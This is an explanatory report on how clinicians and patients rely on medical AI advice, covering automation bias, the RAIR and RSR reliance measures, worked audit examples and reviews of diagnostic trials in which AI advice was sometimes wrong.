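# Appropriate reliance on AI in medicine: how warmth, fluency and confidence affect checking

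## What it means to rely on medical AI appropriately

Doctors and patients now put medical questions to AI systems, especially chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which generate text. The answers are often right and sometimes wrong, and the reader usually cannot tell which from the answer alone. Appropriate reliance means following such advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The idea comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls, where people working with an accurate machine did not always get accurate results. People like medical chatbots because they are friendly (warmth), write smoothly (fluency) and sound sure (confidence), but these qualities may also lead people to check the answers less.

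### A case of breathlessness

A hypothetical 38-year-old woman has been short of breath for two days. Her heart races on the stairs, her chest feels tight, and she has slept badly since a dispute at work. She had surgery to repair her knee three weeks ago, and the calf of that leg is sore, which she attributes to the operation. The cause of her breathlessness is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled from her leg to her lung and can kill her if untreated.

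A woman types her symptoms into a chatbot. The reply is calm and well written. It opens with a sympathetic line about how frightening breathlessness can be, gives anxiety as the most likely cause, explains how stress produces a racing heart and a tight chest, and ends with a breathing exercise, but it doesn't mention blood clots.

In one version of the case, the reader is her general practitioner (GP), halfway through a clinic that is running late. The operation is in her notes. In perhaps ten minutes, the GP can look at the leg, measure her oxygen level and send her for tests.

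In the other version, she is alone with her phone at eleven at night. She knows about the operation and the calf, but not that either has anything to do with her lungs, and her only real way to check the answer is to find a doctor. Reading the answer makes her feel better. *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026) quotes the urologist Ashwin Ramaswamy, who thinks many patients want "relief from the burden of uncertainty". A calm answer gives that relief equally well whether it is right or wrong.

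### Trust and reliance

A GP might follow a chatbot's advice to send a patient home because the waiting room is full, even without trusting the chatbot much. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a much-cited review, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which in this case means what the GP does with the advice.

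Beliefs about a system shape trust in it, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated aid and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a system they don't fully trust. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults early in the year, and 19% of those who had used AI for health advice gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. A patient deterred by that cost may act on an answer she only half believes. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

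Lee and See point out that people may also trust a whole system when only some of its functions deserve it. For example, someone who has seen a chatbot explain cholesterol results well still doesn't know whether it can rule out a blood clot.

### The four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or reject it, which gives four combinations. To illustrate all four with the breathless woman, suppose that on another day the chatbot had said she might have a clot and urged her to go to hospital.

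| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice** ("possible clot, go to hospital") | Appropriate reliance: she gets treatment in time | Under-reliance: she stays at home with a clot |
| **Wrong advice** ("anxiety, try a breathing exercise") | Over-reliance: she stays at home with a clot | Appropriate reliance: the GP examines the leg and sends her to hospital |

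Over-reliance and under-reliance on automation are both old problems. Lee and See's example of over-reliance is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of under-reliance is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

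The table is limited because it records only what happened, not how the person reached the decision. A GP who ignores every AI answer will reject all the wrong ones, and a GP who accepts every answer will score very well as long as the system is nearly always right. Two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), partly address this by taking the person's own first answer into account. Real decisions also may not fit a single column. For example, the GP could take anxiety as the working diagnosis and still order a blood test for clots.

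Under-reliance also harms patients, though it is easy to mistake for caution. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Swedish randomised trial in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. Radiologists who dismissed the system's correct prompts would miss some of those extra cancers.

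The same review covers a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with access to the LLM GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why physicians gained so little from using the model. Possible explanations in the paper include poor prompting and physicians dismissing correct suggestions that clashed with their first impression. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so physicians now lose more by rejecting correct suggestions.

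Sánchez notes that clinicians may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, and also for disregarding a correct one. A designer who responds to over-reliance by making users suspicious of everything will replace some cases of following wrong recommendations with cases of rejecting correct ones.

### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The psychologist Linda Skitka, who studied it for NASA, describes two kinds of error it causes (Skitka, in *Automation*). People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong cue without verifying it or despite contradictory information, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

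The answer about anxiety can lead to both kinds of error. A GP who accepts the diagnosis makes an error of commission, and one who never asks about the calf because the answer didn't mention clots makes an error of omission. The omission is probably harder to catch, since there is no statement to disagree with.

Skitka measured both errors in 80 students who flew simulated flights, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid and watched the gauges throughout. On six other events, the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students followed the recommendation an average of 3.92 times.

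Even so, the group with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aid's benefit was larger than the harm from automation bias, so these students would have done worse without the aid.

The pattern seen in the flight simulator also holds in a medical task. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which 120 students near the end of a medical degree prescribed drugs for nine simulated scenarios. Compared with no alerts, correct alerts reduced the number of prescribing errors the students missed by 38% to 47%, depending on the type of scenario, while incorrect decision support increased it by 25% to 33%. The students also accepted false alerts, at rates between 52% and 66%. The highest rate was in simple, uninterrupted scenarios, so difficulty alone does not explain the errors.

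### When people check

Nobody checks everything. A GP who verified every line of every AI answer would save no time by using one. A simple account of when people do check is that they do it when the expected gain seems to justify the effort:

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Here *p* is the perceived chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would expose the error, *L* is the harm the person thinks the error would do, and *c* is the effort of checking. Hardly anyone works this out consciously. The account requires only that people tend to check more when *p*, *d* or *L* is higher and less when *c* is higher.

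Suppose, using invented numbers, that the GP would spend up to 1,000 minutes to prevent one missed clot, a check takes 10 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and the reassuring answer is wrong for 2 patients in 100. Each check is then worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 16 minutes, more than the 10 it takes, so the GP should check. Now suppose that calm, polished wording leads the GP to put the chance of error at 1 in 100. The check then seems worth only 8 minutes, so the GP skips it, even though the answer is still wrong for 2 patients in 100.

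The central worry about ease of use is that warmth, fluency and confidence may make errors seem less likely when the true chance of error hasn't changed. People are right to check a system less when it becomes more accurate, but these qualities may lead them to check less when it hasn't.

Sánchez calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested the idea directly. Lee and See, writing earlier, review work in which computers that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, while those that used "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive users. Wording can evidently affect whether people like and accept a system. Experiments that change a chatbot's tone while holding its accuracy fixed can test whether tone also affects how carefully people check its answers.

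The other terms matter too, and in the breathlessness case they all make checking less likely. A radiologist can check a flagged spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but Sánchez observes that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so *c* is high for the kind of answer a chatbot gives. For the woman at home, *d* is close to zero unless she finds a doctor. The word "anxiety" lowers *L* because a harmless diagnosis draws attention away from the dangerous ones.

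Any version of the account that rests on *p* alone has trouble explaining how Skitka's students behaved. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 81% or 82%, when it was actually 94%, yet they still followed its wrong directives. Low stakes may explain part of this, and so may effort, since the students also had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick the whole time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, concludes that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, that this affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not fix the problem.

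The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that organisations often bring in AI tools to lighten clinicians' mental load, but clinicians may review the output less carefully to get that benefit. They could therefore leave a chatbot's output unchecked even if its tone is neutral.

Making people accountable is not a simple way to get them to check automation more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested how pilots handled airline-style automation failures in simulated flights. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Perhaps pilots who are already careful are also more likely to feel accountable.

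### How widely people use these systems

Most physicians who use AI do not yet use it for diagnosis. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 US physicians, in which 81% said they use AI at work, up from 38% in 2023 (AMA, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*). Physicians use it mostly for research summaries and paperwork, and only 17% use it to assist with diagnosis.

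British figures are similar. Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, surveyed 1,004 GPs in January and found that 52% used generative AI in their practice. Of those users, 28% (about 14% of all respondents) used it for differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The survey used a convenience sample, which may not represent the profession.

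More often, the person relying on medical AI is a patient alone with a phone. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults, which found that 34% use chatbots for health, 25% use them to find out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. In KFF's early-2026 poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and many of the rest presumably had no need to.

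In a May poll of another 2,480 adults, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before. Of those regular users, 69% felt confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, compared with 51% of people who used AI for health occasionally or never. KFF did not test whether the regular users were better at telling the two apart.

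## Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

KFF could have tested its regular users by giving them right and wrong advice on questions with known answers and recording whether they followed it. Researchers who measure reliance do roughly this, but most also ask for the person's own answer before showing the advice. Without that first answer, they can't tell whether the advice caused a wrong final answer. If a chatbot tells a GP that the breathless woman has anxiety and the GP sends her home, the chatbot may have misled the GP, or the GP may already have thought it was anxiety.

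### The test procedure

Psychologists developed this before-and-after method to study how people use advice from other people. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, adapted it to measure reliance on AI. For a medical system, the steps are:

1. The tester collects cases with known answers, along with the AI's advice on each, and makes sure that some of the advice is wrong.
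2. The clinician or patient reads a case without any advice and records an answer.
3. The AI's advice appears, in the wording and layout that the real product would use.
4. The person records a final answer, which may be the same as the first.

Participants should get no feedback between cases, because learning that the AI has just made a mistake would change how they treat its next answer.

Testers include wrong advice to measure whether people resist it, but it measures this only when the person's first answer was right, because otherwise there is no right answer to keep. Testers can't know in advance which cases those will be, so they have to include more wrong advice than the analysis will use.

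Reliance is harder to score for a chatbot than for a system that answers yes or no. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and pointed out that the usual measures assume a fixed right answer, which generated text often lacks. For example, a reply that lists anxiety first and a blood clot third is not simply right or wrong. One option is to score a decision that the text should inform, such as whether the patient needs to go to hospital today.

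The review also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants, often on tasks they knew nothing about, so a hospital has to test doctors to learn how its own doctors will behave.

### RAIR and RSR

The measures defined by Schemmer and colleagues use only the cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases that the AI could have put right:

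$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases that the AI could have spoiled:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases in which the person was right at first and the AI wrong}}$$

Both measures run from 0 to 100%, and higher is better. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the AI confirms the person's first answer, because the result doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

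Neither rate means much without the other. Someone who never switches has an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of zero, while someone who always switches has the reverse. In a yes-or-no task, someone who switches at random in 30% of disagreements will have a RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 70%. The two rates add up to about 100% for anyone who switches at random, so only a sum above 100% is evidence that a person can tell good advice from bad.

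Schemmer and colleagues applied these measures in an experiment in which 200 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, earning a bonus for every right answer. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw which words had influenced it. Among those who saw only the verdict, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. These sum to only 101.5% because participants switched about as often when the AI was wrong (28.1%) as when it was right (29.6%). The high RSR therefore mostly reflects people sticking to their first answers, although the paper treats it as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice.

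With the highlighted words, RAIR rose to 38.9%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, and RSR stayed about the same at 69.5%. The two add up to 108%, which suggests that people were slightly able to tell good advice from bad. But the task was hard. People judged only about 55% of the reviews correctly without advice, so they had little knowledge to check the advice against.

### From the two rates to final accuracy

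RAIR and RSR describe behaviour, so a tester needs three more quantities to work out how many decisions end up right. The first is *p*, the share of cases that people get right unaided (in the earlier account of checking, *p* was the perceived chance of error). The others are *e*, the AI's error rate in cases where the person was right, and *a*, its accuracy in cases where the person was wrong.

People start with a share *p* of right answers. The AI contradicts a fraction *e* of these with wrong advice, and people give way in a fraction 1 − RSR of those cases, so they lose *p* × *e* × (1 − RSR). They start with a share 1 − *p* of wrong answers. The AI offers the right answer to a fraction *a* of these, and people accept it at the rate RAIR, so they gain (1 − *p*) × *a* × RAIR. Putting the two together gives:

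$$\text{final accuracy} = p\,[1 - e(1 - \text{RSR})] + (1 - p)\,a\,\text{RAIR}$$

The formula assumes that people change their answer only to adopt the AI's, which is nearly always true. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of endoscopists looking for early cancer in the gullet, reports 86 wrong answers that examiners corrected after right advice and 5 that they corrected after wrong advice. People can also drop a right answer that the AI has just confirmed. Dermatology doctors did so in 6 of the 23 cases in which they abandoned a right answer, according to figures in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). A tester who has the first and final answers should therefore count the right ones directly, and use the formula to predict what would happen with a different AI or different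 patients.

### An audit of 1,000 decisions

Suppose a hospital audits 1,000 decisions (the numbers here are invented). Its clinicians are right unaided in 700 of them, so *p* is 0.7. The AI gives wrong advice in 70 of those 700, so *e* is 0.1. The clinicians are wrong unaided in the other 300, and the AI gives right advice in 240 of those, so *a* is 0.8.

The hospital is choosing between two versions of the system that give identical advice in different wording. With the plain version, RAIR is 65% and RSR is 60%. With the polished version, clinicians follow more of both the correct and the incorrect advice, so RAIR rises to 80% and RSR falls to 30%.

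| First answer | AI's advice | Decisions | Right at the end, plain version | Right at the end, polished version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 630 | 630 | 630 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 42 | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 156 | 192 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **828** | **843** |

The polished version scores higher on accuracy, 843 to 828, but clinicians using it abandon 49 correct answers, compared with 28 for those using the plain version.

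Which version is better depends on how bad a newly caused error is compared with a missed correction. The polished version leads to 36 more corrections and 21 more new errors, so it is worse if a new error counts more than about 1.7 times (36/21) as much as a missed correction.

There are arguments for and against a weight that high. Schemmer and colleagues see a major ethical difference between someone being misled by an AI and someone who could not have got the case right alone. A hospital might reasonably feel more responsible for harm that its own software introduced. For the patient, however, a clot the GP missed because of the chatbot is no worse than one the GP missed by ignoring its correct advice. Reading the 49 lost cases, as well as counting them, would help. If most are dangerous diagnoses that clinicians dropped for harmless ones, a weight well above 1.7 is easy to defend.

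Accuracy alone will usually favour the more persuasive version. In this audit, each extra percentage point of RAIR adds 2.4 right decisions, while each point of RSR adds only 0.7, because the AI is seldom wrong when the clinician is right. As the AI improves, each point of RSR adds even less, and a rise in overall accuracy becomes weaker evidence of whether people can still resist a bad answer.

The trade-off also occurs in real data. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared ways of explaining an AI's advice. Explanations with examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation. The confidence intervals for these differences were wide, from about 0 to 33 points for RAIR and from 1 to 25 for RSR.

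Schemmer and colleagues also set a harder standard, that the person and the AI together should do better than either would alone. In the audit, the AI alone gets 870 decisions right (630 plus 240), so neither version meets this standard. Clinicians using the plain version reject the AI's wrong advice in 42 cases, but they also reject its right advice in 84. If RSR stayed at 60%, RAIR would have to exceed 82.5% for the clinicians and the AI together to be more accurate than the AI alone.

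### Trust scores, agreement rates and combined scores

Questionnaires are easier to run than this kind of test, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected subjective ratings as well as behavioural data. The ratings predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to rely on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was almost identical with and without the highlighted words (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale), even though RAIR differed by nine points.

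Participants in that experiment who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. Higher trust therefore tends to accompany both more acceptance of correct advice and less rejection of incorrect advice, and the questionnaire can't show which effect is larger.

Agreement rates measure behaviour, but not whether the advice was right. If the audited decisions are yes-or-no, clinicians end up agreeing with the AI in 874 cases with the plain version and 931 with the polished one. A supplier could advertise the higher figure as better adoption, though it includes 21 more cases in which a clinician gave up a right answer.

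*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same agreement rate can lead to very different accuracy. If an AI is right in seven cases out of ten and a person follows seven of its ten recommendations, the person's final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven they follow. Picking them at random gives 58% on average. Accuracy can also rise by the same amount through opposite changes in behaviour. In another of the paper's examples, two kinds of explanation both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, one by making people follow the AI less often and the other by making them follow it much more often.

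Splitting the results by whether the AI was right helps show whether reliance is appropriate. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that radiography students' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points overall after they saw an AI's feedback. It rose by 13.0 points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

Some researchers combine everything into a single "appropriate reliance" score, but such a score can rise even when people get no better at overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised such a score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

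Scores with the same name may also have different denominators. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, pooled six diagnostic studies with more than 300 medical professionals and found appropriate reliance of 28%. This is not comparable to a RAIR of 65%, because their score divides by all decisions, including those in which the AI agreed with the clinician. Agreement counts as a success only if the clinician's confidence then moved in the right direction. The AI contradicted the clinician's first opinion in 27% of cases, so handling every disagreement correctly would have contributed at most 27 percentage points to the score.

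### How often the AI should be wrong in a test

Testers need plenty of wrong advice to measure how well people resist it, and many experiments include far more than a real product would give. The AI in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that it was right on only half. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) studied warm and neutral chatbots that gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. In a mammography experiment described by Sánchez, 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set were wrong, and Sánchez warns against applying the experiment's figures directly to practice.

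A high AI error rate in the test cases distorts overall accuracy. Suppose the hospital tests the same two versions on cases where the AI is wrong half the time, so that *e* and *a* are both 0.5, while RAIR and RSR stay the same. The formula gives about 658 right decisions per 1,000 for the plain version and 575 for the polished one, both below the 700 that clinicians get right unaided. The hospital would wrongly conclude that the AI does harm and that the polished version is much worse than the plain one. In ordinary use, both versions help, and clinicians are slightly more accurate with the polished one.

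The tester can fix this part of the problem by taking RAIR and RSR from the experiment and putting realistic values of *p*, *e* and *a* into the formula. This works only if people behave the same way when errors are rare, and they probably don't. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research showing that people depend on automation more as it becomes more reliable, although by less than the improvement warrants. Participants who keep catching an AI's mistakes are likely to grow wary of it, so a test with many errors may make over-reliance look rarer than it will be in practice.

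Research on visual search also suggests that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that when 1% of cases had cancer, mammogram readers missed cancers that they found when half the cases did. These studies varied how rare the targets were, not how rare the AI's errors were, so they are only an analogy. Still, a GP who has read 200 good AI answers in a row is in much the same position as someone searching for a rare target.

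One compromise is to keep the AI's error rate close to the real one, place the wrong answers well into the session, and spread them over many participants. The mammography experiment used part of this approach by making the first ten suggestions correct, so that readers would find the system credible.

### Small denominators

At realistic error rates, few cases can be used to calculate RSR. The audit covers 1,000 decisions, but the plain version's RSR of 60% is calculated from only 70 of them, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 49% to 71%. Narrowing the interval to ten points either side would take about 92 such cases, or 1,300 decisions. If a better AI were wrong in only 1% of the cases that clinicians get right, the same precision would take about 13,000 decisions. The interval is also wider if a few clinicians contribute most of the cases, because one person's decisions tend to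 be similar.

Published studies have this problem. For example, the RSR of 64.6% reported by Chanda and colleagues comes from 48 decisions by 46 physicians, about one each. With so few decisions per physician, the figure can roughly describe the group, but it can't be used to identify which physicians are too trusting.

A large denominator can mislead too. With the plain version, the AI talks clinicians out of 28 of their 700 right answers, or 4%. But it contradicts only 70 of those answers, so it talks them out of 40% of the right answers it contradicts. The 4% is low mainly because the AI rarely gives wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied teams answering questions with AI help, reports that the AI misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they were right at first. A buyer who sees a figure like this should ask how many of those people received any wrong advice.

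### Comparison groups and anchoring

People sometimes change an answer, for better or worse, just because they see the case a second time. A before-and-after test can't separate those changes from the AI's effect unless another group also answers twice, without advice.

A comparison group without AI is even more important when the test doesn't record a first answer, because people and AI systems often make the same mistakes independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) estimated that when the AI's suggestion was wrong, 56% of physicians' leading diagnoses matched it if they could see it, and 39% matched it if they couldn't.

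People who have recorded a first answer may be reluctant to give it up, a problem known as anchoring. In the six studies pooled by Cabitza and colleagues, clinicians kept their first answer in 72% of disagreements with the simulated AI, although the AI was right about 80% of the time overall. It is unclear how much of this came from recording the answer, because clinicians answered first in all six studies. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that anchoring lowered RAIR in their experiment, and note that answering first may also reduce over-reliance. A before-and-after test could therefore make a product look safer than it is for a GP who opens the chatbot before forming an opinion, or for a patient who never forms one.

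The alternative is to randomly assign people to work unaided or to see the case and the advice together, then compare the groups separately on cases where the advice is right and cases where it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy well above the unaided level on the 46 questions the AI got right, but did not meaningfully improve it on the 76 the AI got wrong.

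This method gives the same results for the audit as the before-and-after test. The AI's advice is wrong in 130 cases. Unaided clinicians get 70 of these right (54%), and clinicians using the plain version get 42 right (32%). Dividing 42 by 70 gives the RSR of 60%. The advice is right in the other 870 cases, where right decisions rise from 630 to 786. This gain of 156 out of a possible 240 gives the RAIR of 65%. The calculation needs the same assumption as the accuracy formula. It also needs more participants than the before-and-after test, because some of the difference between the groups will come from differences between the people in them. It gives rates only for the group, because no one in it has a first answer to compare with the final one.

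## Estimating how often clinicians accept wrong advice

Published figures for how often clinicians accept wrong AI advice range from 0.2% to more than 75%, and both figures come from the same trial of lung pathologists. Much of the spread comes from what researchers counted and what they compared it with, although clinicians and tasks also differ.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a trial that deliberately gave some physicians wrong advice. The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using conventional diagnostic resources and, if they wished,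 recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A randomly chosen half got ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registry entry for the trial, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

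The physicians who got the altered advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score mainly reflects the physician's choice of leading diagnosis, which earns 18 points if it is the most accurate one and 9 if it is reasonable but less accurate. Each of the other items, which cover plausible alternatives, evidence for and against them, and next steps, earns at most 1 point. The leading diagnosis was worth only 2 points in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an entry dating from before the trial began. The heavier weight makes the score more sensitive to a wrong diagnosis taken from ChatGPT. On the leading diagnosis alone, the two groups scored 76.1% and 90.5%, an adjusted gap of 18.3 percentage points.

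These averages understate the effect of the wrong advice, because both groups got the same advice on three of the six vignettes. If the planted errors affected only the vignettes that contained them, and all six were about equally hard, physicians scored roughly 62% for the leading diagnosis when the advice was wrong and 90% when it was right. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a journal digest, so the drop was presumably steeper among those who read the advice.

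It is tempting to conclude that ChatGPT misled physicians in 28 cases out of 100, but the trial doesn't show that. Both groups had AI advice. One group did better partly because right advice corrected some of its mistakes, and the other did worse partly because wrong advice spoiled some of its right answers. If *p* is the share of cases that physicians would get right unaided, the gap is the sum of the two effects:

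$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{(1-p)\,\text{RAIR}}_{\text{lost help}} + \underbrace{p\,(1-\text{RSR})}_{\text{new errors}}$$

The trial had no unaided group, so *p* is unknown. If unaided physicians would have scored 90%, the right advice added nothing and the whole gap consists of new errors. If they would have scored 62%, the wrong advice did not lower scores on net, and the second group only missed the help that the first group received. A value in between, such as 75%, also fits the results and gives a RAIR of 60% and an RSR of 82%. Lost help would then account for about 15 points of the gap and new errors for about 13.

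A hospital without AI should count only the new errors against the product, because its clinicians have no AI help to lose. For that hospital, the 14 points would overstate the harm of introducing AI. A hospital that already uses the system and is considering paying for a more accurate one should count both the new errors and the lost help, since correct advice would prevent the errors and restore the help.

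The trial is also weaker evidence about training than it first appears. As Sánchez points out, every participant had been through the course, so the result shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect, but not whether training reduced it. The same goes for fluency. NEJM Clinician presents the trial as a test of a "fluency trap", but the researchers changed the accuracy of ChatGPT's advice and not its style, so plainer wording might have misled just as many physicians. (The same group has since tried a behavioural nudge against automation bias on 72 physicians, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.)

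### Mistakes that physicians would have made anyway

The primary care simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues has an unaided group, and the AI ran in the background for those physicians without showing them its answers. The study can therefore measure how often physicians reach the AI's wrong answer on their own.

Thirteen family physicians from Madrid's health service each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of the consultations, an AI showed the physician a running list of possible diagnoses with brief reasons and suggested questions. In the other 120, it listened but displayed nothing. Physicians named the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the list and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first choice was right in 57.0% of consultations with the list and 47.8% without it, but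 that difference was inconclusive.

In the 98 consultations where the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians' first choice matched it 55.8% of the time when they could see it and 38.8% when they could not. The difference is 17 percentage points (confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so the data are compatible with no effect or a very large one. Physicians who could not see the suggestion still often made the same mistake, probably because the researchers chose difficult cases.

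Some of the physicians who agreed with a wrong suggestion would otherwise have given a different wrong answer, so not every such agreement meant losing a right answer. The paper's counts allow a rough estimate of the loss, assuming that when the AI was right, a physician's first choice counted as a match if and only if it was also right.

| AI's leading suggestion | Physician right, suggestion hidden | Physician right, suggestion shown |
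|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

On these figures, seeing the suggestion raised accuracy by about 18 points when it was right and lowered it by about 18 points when it was wrong. That corresponds to a RAIR of roughly 50% and an RSR of roughly 39%. The counts are small and the table doesn't account for the same physicians and cases recurring, so the RSR in particular could easily be far off. Still, the figures suggest that the inconclusive result on agreement is not a good reason to feel reassured.

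At least one of the authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the system. Three physicians who didn't know which consultations had used the AI judged the diagnoses, and the researchers published their data and code, which limits how far this tie could have affected the scoring. A bigger concern is that physicians in both groups could not use guidelines, web searches or colleagues, and the researchers acknowledge that these ordinary resources might have narrowed the gap between the groups. A vendor's satisfaction score is also a poor guide to how well users cope with its system's errors. Participants rated this system 4.46 out of 5 for satisfaction, even though its leading suggestion was wrong in more than a third of the consultations in which they saw it.

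### A low harm rate from an AI that is rarely wrong

The figures of 0.2% and more than 75% come from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built an AI that reads slides of lung tissue and tested it with eight pathologists at one hospital. Each pathologist read the same 658 cases with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy was 91.7% with the AI and 83.2% without it.

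The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 pairs, or 2.3%. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one, which gives the high figure of 77.5%. The low figure comes from a stricter definition of harm, which counts only pairs where the pathologist was right without the AI but gave its wrong answer when using it. There were 12 such pairs, which is 10% of the 120 and 0.2% of all 5,264.

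Neither percentage measures how well the pathologists resisted wrong advice. The 77.5% overstates how often they gave in to it, because in 81 of the 93 matches the pathologist was also wrong without the AI. Three of the four tasks offered only two answers, such as benign or malignant, so on those tasks a pathologist who was wrong on the same case as the AI necessarily gave the same answer. The 0.2% understates how often they gave in, because nearly all of the 5,264 pairs included no wrong advice.

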